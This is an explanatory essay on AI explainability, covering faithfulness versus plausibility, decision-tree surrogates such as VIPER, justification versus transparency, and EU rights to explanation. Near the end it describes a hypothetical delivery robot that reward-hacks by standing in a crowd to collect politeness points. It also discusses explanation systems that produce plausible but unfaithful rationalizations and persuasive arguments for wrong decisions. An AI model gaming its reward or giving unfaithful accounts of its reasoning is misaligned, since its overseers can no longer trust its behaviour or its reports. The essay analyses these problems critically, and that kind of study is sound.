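In a report for the US standards agency NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) draws on experimental psychology to divide the terms in yet another way. He reserves "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation tells users what the output means for their purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. For the robot in the empty building, "it estimated −10 for the short corridor and −8 for the long one" is an explanation, and "your parcel will arrive four steps later than it could have" is an interpretation.

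Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting as turning one explanation into a more understandable one. The new explanation may cover fewer cases, approximate the old one, or restate it exactly in a more familiar form. An exact restatement may still not help, just as someone who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation.

In research on agents that work with people, Verhagen and colleagues treat transparency as the system's disclosure of information and interpretability as the knowledge the user gains. A rescue robot that announces "we should search the kitchen" is being transparent, and if it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it is explaining. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is transparent only if its user can readily understand the account of its decisions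 and that account matches how the system actually decides. Publishing every weight of the robot's network would not meet this definition.

From here on, transparency means that a system's inner workings are open to inspection, and interpretability has Biran and Cotton's meaning. The two often occur separately. The robot's network is completely transparent to the engineer who has its weights, but she can barely interpret it. If she lays a grey mat over the red floor and sees the robot take the short corridor, she learns the cause of its detours without looking inside the network.

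### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can also believe they understand a decision when they don't. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. If the robot avoids an empty corridor because the floor is red, "somebody was in the way" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. "The floor was red" is faithful, though many people would find it strange.

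Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model. Helping users perform better does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a program that highlights words with each output of a language model, choosing random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

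Researchers often measure a surrogate model's fidelity, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. Using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. But the tree that tests for people reasons differently from the robot's network, even though they give the same answers in all the old buildings.

Rudin describes a real case of this kind involving COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Her point concerns what the program computes, and a program that does not use race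 can still produce very different scores for different racial groups.

### Must every post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Her argument can be set out in six steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that should reproduce most of its behaviour.
2. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
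3. Nobody would then need the black box, because the explanation could replace it.
4. So an explanation that does not make the black box unnecessary misrepresents it for some inputs.
5. A user cannot tell which inputs these are. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and hers may be one of them.
6. So she can trust neither the explanation nor the black box, and people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

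Rudin considers it largely a myth that interpretable models are much less accurate, so in her view the recommendation in step 6 would not usually sacrifice much accuracy. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. Her evidence is strongest for data with meaningful features such as age. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, which the robot needs to process its camera images, but she thinks some interpretability is possible there too.

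Step 2 equates matching outputs with matching computations. The robot's network may have a million weights, but a two-line rule about red floors correctly predicts every corridor the robot will take. Rudin could reply that the owner should then replace the network with the rule. That is good advice, but in giving it she would concede that a simple account of a complicated system can be right about every output.

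Step 1 leaves out explanations that do not model the whole system. For example, "With a grey floor, the robot would have taken the short corridor" is exactly true, but it could not replace the network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues, in reply to Rudin, that local explanations may complement global understanding instead of competing with it.

A more general objection to steps 4 to 6 is that useful idealisations, such as Newtonian physics, are also false in some cases. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every interpretation to lose information, and they would ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

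People can use an idealisation safely if they know where it fails, but a user of a surrogate with 90% fidelity usually doesn't know which cases make up the other 10%. If she knows that the tree that tests for people fails wherever crowds and red floors don't occur together, she can safely use it to predict routes in the old buildings, where they do. Rudin's argument therefore works against explanations whose limits nobody has established, but not against approximation in general.

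### Testing explanations for consistency

Those limits are hard to establish because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose testing explanations for consistency instead. They take the idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, that result is unlikely to come from a weakness in any one of them.

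Their first requirement applies to each method separately. Let *z* be an input together with the model's output, *X(z)* the explanation a method gives for it, *d′* a measure of distance between cases, and *d* a measure of distance between explanations. Then:

*if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ*

*if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′*

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones, with occasional exceptions. The thresholds depend on the context. Schuster and Boge then require different methods with the same goal to agree on the same case:

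*d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε*

Here *X̂* is the other method, and *φ* converts its output into a comparable form. The methods must also not agree merely because they give the same explanation for very different cases.

Popular methods often fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which most kinds of saliency map looked very similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one offered as evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

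Schuster and Boge accept that passing the tests does not prove an explanation correct, and how well it predicts correctness has yet to be measured. Suppose three engineers use different methods to build surrogates from the robot's runs in the old buildings, but all describe each scene by the number of people and omit the colour of the floor. Their surrogates will all give the same explanation, that the robot avoids crowds. All three are wrong, and their "lies" are not independent because their data have the same gap.

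### Extracting a decision tree from a policy

For agents, the most common surrogate is a decision tree. Saulières counts 34 works that build a readable surrogate of a policy, and 17 of them use trees. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced one such method, called VIPER. They wanted to prove that policies are safe, which is much easier for a tree than for a neural network. VIPER works as follows:

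1. Let the trained network act for several runs, and record each state it visits and the action it chooses there.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the action from the state.
3. Let the tree act, and record the states that the tree visits, each with the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, train a new tree on all of them, and return to step 3.
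5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The loop comes from an older method called DAGGER, which counts all errors equally. VIPER weights them by what they could cost. Before training each tree, it resamples the records so that a state *s* appears in proportion to

*w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)*

*V(s)* is the expected return from *s* onward when the network chooses the actions, and the minimum is the Q-value of the worst action in *s*. At the robot's junction, the weight is −8 − (−10) = 2. At the top of a staircase, where the right action has a value of −5 and driving on has a value of −105, the weight is 100. VIPER therefore draws a record from the staircase 50 times as often as one from the junction, which gives the staircase more influence on the tree's training.

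Bastani and colleagues tested the method on several standard control problems:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (perfect) | 21 (perfect) |
| Simplified Pong, against a wall | 31 | 250 (perfect) | 250 (perfect) |
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (perfect) | 200 (perfect) |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

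DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

The Pong tree is readable partly because Bastani and colleagues gave it the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network plays from the screen. The tree can match the network's choices, but it cannot copy how the network computes them from pixels.

VIPER's Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so a person can work out any single move in at most 16 comparisons, but nobody can keep 769 nodes in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls VIPER's trees explainable because one can always find the rules behind an action, but says deep ones are not interpretable in Lipton's sense of simulatability. Erasmus and colleagues observe that trees distilled from useful networks tend to be very large. Shrinking a tree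 makes it easier to understand but less accurate.

A tree like this can explain the network or replace it, and the difference matters when the tree is wrong. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in testing, but a program that searched for possible failures found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not have this fault, so the tree is an unfaithful explanation of it. If the tree replaces the network, the fault is just a bug in the controller, and Bastani and colleagues could find it, fix it by adding one node, and prove that no others remained. They had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. Rudin's argument applies to the tree as an explanation, but she would welcome it as a replacement.

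### How small errors compound

If a surrogate for a classifier is wrong about 1% of inputs, it makes about ten errors on a thousand inputs. A surrogate policy can do much worse, because each error changes what it encounters next. Suppose a tree copies the robot's turns with 99% accuracy as long as it stays on the network's usual routes. After one wrong turn, it is in a corridor that the network never visited, so the training data contain nothing like it. In the worst case, every later turn is wrong too. On a trip of 20 turns, the tree then makes about 2 wrong turns on average, compared with 0.2 if it could recover from each error at once. On a trip of 40 turns, it makes about 7.2 instead of 0.4, so doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples the errors.

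Step 3 of VIPER addresses this by collecting the states that the tree itself reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, and recording what the network would do there. Some errors remain too costly to recover from, however. If the pole falls off the cart, all later reward is lost. Bastani and colleagues compare how much return a copied policy can lose over *T* steps, leaving out minor terms:

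*DAGGER: loss ≤ u·T·ε*

*Weighted version: loss ≤ T·ε*

For DAGGER, *ε* is the training error and *u* is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. When one error can lose all later reward, *u* grows with *T*, so the bound grows with *T²*. The weighted version weights each error by the reward it could lose, so its bound grows only with *T*, provided that the policy is accurate in the critical states. The proof does not cover decision trees, because their training lacks a mathematical property that the proof requires. It therefore gives a reason to expect weighting to help VIPER, but no guarantee.

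Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which a policy that usually agrees with the best policy earns far less than one that rarely does. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a row of 21 positions. It earns 33 points if it moves left nine times and then down, and 32.5 if it moves right to the end. A policy that always moves left agrees with the best policy on 10 of its 11 decisions but misses the turn down and earns nothing, while a policy that always moves right agrees on only 1 of 11 and earns 32.5. A fidelity of 91% is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate policy performs well, unless whole runs are also compared.

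### Policies learned in readable form

Training a policy that is readable from the start makes copying unnecessary. Saulières counts 54 such works, which use hierarchies of policies (20), rules (12), decision trees (10), graphs (5), equations (4) and programs (3). Only 12 of the 20 works on hierarchies are about interpretability, so the total is somewhat too high. In one of the tree methods, Silva and colleagues train a tree with gradual branches, so that the usual training methods for neural networks work on it, and then convert the branches into yes-or-no tests. In their user study, the resulting trees were more interpretable than a neural network.

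The advantage over a surrogate is that the policy people read is the one that acts. A direct search may also find better small trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. The network that VIPER imitates may rely on distinctions that a small tree cannot represent, and the tree would then perform better with a simpler strategy.

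A policy can be hard to interpret even when it is written in a readable form. Saulières describes a method that learns policies as sets of logical clauses but needs so many clauses that people struggle to interpret them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Researchers made this claim about attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words, until later studies cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

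The inputs also have to be readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent work in this area assumes a deep learning system that picks out the objects in an image. A rule about red floors likewise needs something to detect a red floor from camera pixels. If a neural network does this, people can read the rule but not how the network recognizes a red floor.

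### What a readable rule leaves out

Suppose the owner replaces the robot's network with two lines:

*If the short corridor has a red floor, take the long corridor.*

*Otherwise, take the short corridor.*

Anyone can apply this rule by hand, and each part of it has an obvious meaning, so it is both simulatable and decomposable. But nobody can tell from the rule alone where the robot will end up, because that also depends on the building. In one building, the long corridor leads to the destination in 8 steps. In another, a locked door forces the robot back to the junction, where the floor is still red, so it takes the long corridor again and repeats the loop until its battery runs out.

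The next state depends on both the policy and the environment: *s′ = f(s, π(s))*, where *f* describes how the building responds to the robot's action. To simulate a whole trip, a person has to simulate the building as well, including chance events.

Bastani and colleagues had a readable decision tree with a perfect score at Atari Pong, but they could not prove that it would never lose, because they had no model of how the game works. For a simplified version, they had equations for the ball and the paddle, and could prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. They first had to fix a bug near the edge of the screen, which they could do either by adding a node to the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. Whether the original tree was safe therefore depended on the length of the paddle.

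The robot's rule also does not show why it is a good one, because it does not include the lengths of the corridors, the chance of a collision or the penalties. A person can read a policy perfectly without being able to judge whether its decisions are right, which is a matter of justification.

Developers of rule-based programs met the same difficulty decades ago. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), the first expert systems explained a decision by listing the rules that led to it, but these lists lacked information about the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them. The next generation added explanations of strategy. Čyras and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning systems can hardly be called explainable just because they use symbols people can read. The robot's owner would need at least a map of the building and the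 list of penalties alongside the two lines.

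## Justification: showing that a decision is right

The robot's owner can use a map of the building and a list of the penalties to calculate that the detour around a crowd is better by 2 points on average, without knowing anything about the network. This calculation doesn't include the colour of the floor, even though the colour made the robot turn.

### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

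The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts in light of. An explanatory reason helps to explain why she acted, whether or not it favoured the action or she thought of it.

Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But the minister introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That motivating reason does not justify the tax, though the tax may still be a good policy.

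In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the normative, motivating and explanatory reasons for a killing all differ. Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because Iago has convinced him that she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her, because she has been faithful and infidelity would not justify killing her anyway. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since that is what he considers when he decides. The explanatory reason is his belief that she was unfaithful. Philosophers disagree about whether something false can be a reason, and some would say that Othello had only an "apparent reason".

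| Kind of reason | Othello | Robot, crowded corridor | Robot, empty corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | None | The crowd, because the risk of a collision costs more than the extra steps | None |
| Motivating | Desdemona's supposed infidelity | None, unless a red floor can count as one | The same |
| Explanatory | His belief that she was unfaithful | The red floor, and the training that linked red floors to crowds | The same |

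The robot's row for motivating reasons is doubtful. A motivating reason is usually something the agent sees as favouring the action, and nothing suggests that the network sees a red floor as favouring any action.

A single normative reason rarely settles what to do. There is a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. Similarly, the crowd is a reason to avoid the short corridor and the extra steps are a reason to avoid the long one, so justifying a choice of corridor requires weighing these reasons against each other.

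Whether a decision is right can also depend on whether it is judged by all the facts or by what the agent knew. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone whose light switch, through an unforeseeable coincidence, will badly burn a neighbour if he flips it. He should not flip it given all the facts, but he may given what he knows. Similarly, the robot's detour around a crowd often turns out to have been unnecessary, but it was still right given the risk. The detour in the empty corridor cannot be defended this way, because the camera image showed that nobody was there.

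If the camera had failed, the engineers might have had an excuse, which is different from a justification. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a host who unknowingly serves a poisoned cake. On one view, serving it was still wrong, but the host is not to blame.

### The case for justification over transparency

Some philosophers think that people who ask for explanations of AI decisions should be asking for justifications. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people can trust a system without understanding it, provided it is reliable and someone can justify its use. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. An appeals judge likewise checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to discover that judge's true motives.

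A more sweeping argument, also from 2026, is that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary. On this view, a decision is correct if it meets the standards that suit the context. In medicine, for example, a treatment should fit the patient's interests and priorities. A system is justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct, which takes more than a good track record. A prisoner denied parole wants to know what makes her dangerous, and telling her that the psychiatrist is usually right is not enough.

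The defenders imagine a system called Justifiable AI, in which an opaque model recommends a decision and a second model writes an argument for why the recommendation is correct. The second model is trained on the relevant subject matter, including moral philosophy. Its argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation.

In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend it. The system recommends palliative care, partly because Dave belongs to a particular ethnic group. Sharing food is central to life in his community, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy those meals. This makes palliative care right for him, but Susan has overlooked how much sharing food matters to him, and rechecking her reasoning does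 not reveal the mistake. She would see it if she were given an argument about food. If she and Dave learned only that the system had used his ethnicity, they might reject good advice.

The argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. People want transparency for four purposes: to make procedures fair, to plan around decisions, to contest them and to know whom or what to trust.
2. For all four, what matters is whether decisions meet the right standards and whether the people who make them act on good reasons.
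3. Transparency shows which inputs a system used, and these are usually proxies for the features that make a decision correct, as ethnicity was for Dave's love of food.
4. So transparency alone does not show whether a decision meets the standards.
5. A sound justification does show this, because it identifies the features themselves.
6. A human reads the justification and makes the final decision.
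7. So justifiability serves every purpose at least as well as transparency, and nobody needs both.

Step 4 is true of the robot. "The floor was red" explains the detour equally well in the crowded corridor, where the detour was right, and in the empty one, where it was wrong.

### Convincing arguments for wrong decisions

Step 5 is about sound justifications, but the second model writes an argument for every recommendation, including the bad ones. People may find a bad argument convincing and follow advice they would otherwise have questioned.

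The defenders give three replies. First, this risk is separate from whether a genuine justification has any force. Second, developers can make systems reliable as well as justifiable, which leaves fewer bad decisions to argue for. Third, people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one, which is why scientists use peer review. Any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false premise or a bad inference that an expert could find.

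How good the expert has to be depends on the alternatives. The defenders compare a system that is right 99% of the time and gives no arguments with one that is right 80% of the time and argues for every answer. They say that one should sometimes side with the second system, if its argument shows that the first has made a mistake in the case at hand. Suppose both answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They then disagree in 20.6% of cases:

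*0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% (the silent system is right)*

*0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% (the arguing system is right)*

The silent system is right in about 96% of disagreements, or odds of roughly 25 to 1. Even if every right answer from the other system came with a convincing argument, a reader should side with that system only if its wrong answers were convincing less than about 4% of the time. An argument can outweigh a track record, as the defenders say, but few readers are likely to reject bad arguments that reliably.

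How well a justification shows that a decision is right depends largely on how easily the reader can check its premises. To defend the robot's detour around an empty corridor, the second model would have to claim that somebody was there, and anyone with the camera image could see that the claim was false. An argument for a cancer treatment may rest on a dozen claims about clinical trials, which are harder to check.

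### Proxies that nobody notices

Arguments that are reasonable individually can also hide an unreasonable pattern of decisions. The defenders of justifiability themselves give the example of a bank whose system rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, giving as its reason that his score is below 720. For similar white applicants, the cut-off is about 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reads one file at a time notices nothing wrong.

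In response, the defenders propose auditing the justifications for consistency. They argue that audits would still be needed if systems were transparent, because seeing that a system uses race does not prove that its procedure is unfair. Past injustice has affected people's wealth and savings, so an accurate estimate of who will repay a loan may depend partly on race or on a proxy for it, such as an address. They accept that lending on this basis may still have unfair results.

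They also argue that fairness is a property of the bank's procedure, not of the software. Suppose a banker rejects everyone who scores below 700, on the advice of a system that secretly uses a cutoff of 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, the bank has treated everyone alike. If one scores 705, the system will advise rejection because the score is below 700, but the banker can see from the applicant's file that it isn't and approve the loan.

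This works if the system's justifications always use the same cut-off. But a model that can vary its arguments could cite one applicant's credit score, another's short employment history and a third's debts. All three reasons might be true, and an auditor looking for contradictions between them would find none. To discover the bias, she would have to compare how often similar applicants of different races were approved. As the defenders would point out, she could do this without access to the system's inner workings, but she would not need its justifications either.

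Knowing which proxy an algorithm uses can also prompt someone to ask whether its decisions are right. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that allocated healthcare resources by predicting each patient's medical costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. The defenders are right that this alone does not settle whether the algorithm was wrong, since one must first decide whether care should go to those who need it most or to those who would benefit most. But people could hardly have this debate before they knew that the algorithm predicted costs.

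An example from Babic and colleagues has the same weakness. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donor organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less, which shows that understanding is not sufficient for trust. But people would be right to trust it less, and they would know this only because the algorithm was transparent. A second model could have produced a medical justification for each allocation without mentioning the car.

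The comparison with appeals judges is incomplete for a similar reason. Courts do not normally investigate a judge's motives, but they will set aside a judgment if they learn that the judge took a bribe, even if the written reasons are sound. Step 2 is therefore too strong, because people care about how a decision was made as well as whether it was correct.

### When no human makes the final decision

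Step 6 limits the argument to systems that advise people. It therefore does not cover the robot, which turns into a corridor on its own without anyone reading an argument first.

This matters most for planning. Suppose a manager wants the robot to use the short corridor. If it justifies its detours by saying that the corridor was crowded, she clears the corridor, and the robot still takes the long way round. Had she known the true cause, she would have covered the floor instead. The defenders concede that a justification can give bad advice about how to change a system's output, but they reply that only the human's decision matters in the end. This reply doesn't apply to an agent that acts by itself, because its output is the decision.

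Step 1 also leaves out repair. The users DARPA had in mind wanted to know when a system would fail and how to correct it. An engineer could read many sound justifications of the robot's detours in the old buildings and still have no warning of what would happen in the new one, whereas knowing about the red floors would let her predict it.

The argument is most convincing for cases like Susan's, where an expert has the time and knowledge to check the reasoning and then decides for herself. It does not show that transparency is unnecessary for agents.

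### Reporting the system's own reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) propose that systems report something like their motivating reasons. They use the term in a loose, functional sense, for information that helped to determine the output, without implying that the system is aware of anything. In this sense, the red floor was the robot's reason for taking the long corridor.

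Baum and colleagues argue from moral responsibility. Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a system that ranks job applicants. The system is biased and ranks April, a Black woman, too low, so Herbert rejects her. He had good reason to believe that the system was sound, so he does not know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. If the system had reported that it gave great weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might have noticed that the university was a historically Black one. Knowing about these proxies is therefore useful, contrary to the claim that it is useless, because they give Herbert a reason to check the decision even though they do not prove it wrong.

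Disagreement makes the problem worse. Suppose Herbert puts April among his top three candidates and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Comparing track records won't help if his is as good as the system's. If he follows the system only when its choice matches his, there is no point in having it.

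Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement that he would need to tell apart:

- In a disagreement of fact, the two sides describe the world differently. For example, Herbert thinks that April has more work experience than the others, and the system's data say that she has less.
- In a disagreement of relation, they accept the same facts but differ on what those facts count for or against, or how strongly.

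A report of the system's reasons therefore has to state what role each fact played. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The bribe might count against April as a sign of poor character, or it might merely cancel the credit she would otherwise get for a Yale degree. A counterfactual explanation ("without the bribe, the system would have recommended her") is true in both cases, so it does not tell Herbert which of these judgments he would have to disagree with.

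For the robot, such a report might read: "The red floor lowered the estimate for the short corridor by 6 points, which outweighed the 4 steps it would have saved." A supervisor can see that the floor is red, so she doesn't dispute the facts. But she disagrees that a red floor should count against a corridor, and she now knows what to fix.

A report like this is hard to obtain. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may contain no process that resembles reasoning, and that if it does, people may be unable to access or understand it. They suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar cases, and reporting its reasons instead. They point out that the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify a far more complex process. But the simpler system is a surrogate and, like the decision tree that tests for people, it might match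 the network's choices and still report the wrong reason.

A report of motivating reasons is useless if it misdescribes the system, but a justification can still be sound. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later work by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, continues to defend explaining a system's outputs by the system's own reasons. It argues from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well.

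### Rationalizing a game of Frogger

Ehsan and colleagues built a system that explains an agent's behaviour as if a human had done the same thing, which they call rationalization. The system is not designed to describe how the agent actually made its decision. They observe that people often can't say exactly why they acted and, when asked, make up a plausible reason, which others accept as giving some insight into their minds.

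Their agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a field of moving obstacles. They built the explanations in four stages:

1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves. This produced 225 pairs of an action and a remark.
2. The researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for given situations.
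3. They used the grammar to write a sentence for every possible combination of a state, an action and the state that followed.
4. They trained a neural network of a kind used for machine translation to turn each combination into its sentence, and held back a fifth of the examples for testing.

In the test, a sentence counted as accurate if it matched the grammar rule for that situation. The researchers compared the network with a baseline that always used the most common rule, on three maps:

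| Share of the map filled with obstacles | Network | Most common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77.7% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| 75% | 80.0% | 17.8% |

Choosing sentences at random was never accurate. These figures measure how well the sentences fitted the situation, not whether they were true of the agent. The sentences could be true of the agent only by luck, because the translation network received no information about how the agent chose its moves. A human and a learned agent that made the same move in the same place would get the same sentence. The network also received the state that followed the move, which the agent could not have known for certain when it acted.

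In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots that behaved identically in a version of the game that involved fetching food. One robot gave rationalizations, for example that it was waiting for a gap between boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their statements were. The rationalizing robot came first most often and the one with the numbers came last, and all differences were statistically significant. One participant said the rationalizations let them "get into" the robot's mind.

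That participant was mistaken, since the sentences contained nothing from the robot's decision process. The result is good evidence that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It is weaker evidence about whether people prefer rationalizations to true explanations, because neither of the other robots gave any reasons. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationalizations sacrifice accuracy for speed and ease of understanding, and that other explanations may need to supplement them. They leave open how inaccurate the sentences could become before people lost confidence in the robot.

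A rationalization does not automatically justify a decision either. "I'm waiting for a gap" justifies standing still if boulders are in the way and a gap is coming. But a system that had learned to produce that sentence whenever the robot stood still would also produce it when the path was clear.

### Right by what standard?

Justifying an agent's action requires a standard, and the reward function seems to supply one. By that standard, the detour around a crowd is right because its expected return is −8, compared with −10 for the alternative. But this comparison is only as good as the rewards used to calculate the returns.

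The designers set the penalty for a collision at 20 points. If they had set it at 10, driving into the crowd would have been the right decision according to the robot's reward. The people in the corridor would probably not accept that saving 4 steps justified a 30% chance of hitting one of them.

A badly written reward can justify behaviour that its designers never wanted. Suppose they want the robot to be polite, so they add 3 points each time it stops to let somebody pass. Each stop takes one step, which loses it 1 point, so the robot gains 2 points every time. If the corridor is busy and the battery lasts for 500 steps, the robot can earn 1,000 points by standing in the crowd and letting people pass until the battery runs out, while making the delivery by the long corridor earns −8. Standing in the crowd is by far the best decision according to the reward, but it fails the designers' purpose,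 which was to deliver parcels politely. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It is true, in both senses of "expected", that the robot's decision had the highest expected return, but this justifies the behaviour only to someone who accepts the reward.

An owner who asks for a justification may thus be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ:

- Was this the best action according to the network's own estimates?
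- Was it the best according to the reward, given the actual risks?
- Did it serve the purpose for which the designers wrote the reward?
- Was it acceptable to everyone whom it affected?

In the empty corridor, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. For the robot standing in the crowd, the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no.

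Whether an agent's decision is right also depends on what the agent does next. The long corridor is worth −8 only if the robot drives to the end of it. Suppose a flaw in its policy makes the robot turn back after 4 steps, return to the junction and take the short corridor through the crowd. It loses 8 points going there and back and 10 more in the short corridor, for a total of −18. Turning into the long corridor is therefore the wrong decision for this robot, although it would be right for one that drove to the end. This problem doesn't arise for a classifier, because the correctness of its output doesn't depend on its later outputs.

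### What European law requires

People in the European Union have legal rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22(3) also lets the person contest a decision that the law permits because of a contract or their consent.

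The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good. She went to court to find out how the firm had reached its result.

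The court held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the firm used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. The firm also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it reported to her.

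The words "actually applied" exclude a system like Justifiable AI if the customer gets only its argument. An argument that CK's income was too low for a phone contract might be sound, but it would not describe what the firm did with her data. The court requires a faithful account that an ordinary person can understand and use to judge whether to challenge the decision, so complete transparency is not enough either.

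Companies cannot refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right, set out in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (European Union, 2024). People can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR provisions, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover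 Herbert's rejection of April. It applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out. It is therefore uncertain whether people can already use Article 86, because it depends on the Annex III list but gives individuals a right rather than setting a requirement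 for the systems.

Neither law would help someone whose parcel arrived late because of a red floor, since a delay of four steps has no significant effect on anyone. The laws could help someone refused a loan by an agent, which might look up records, query other programs and revise its assessment dozens of times before deciding. The complete log would not satisfy the court, which has ruled out a detailed description of every step, so the lender would have to work out which steps had led to the refusal.

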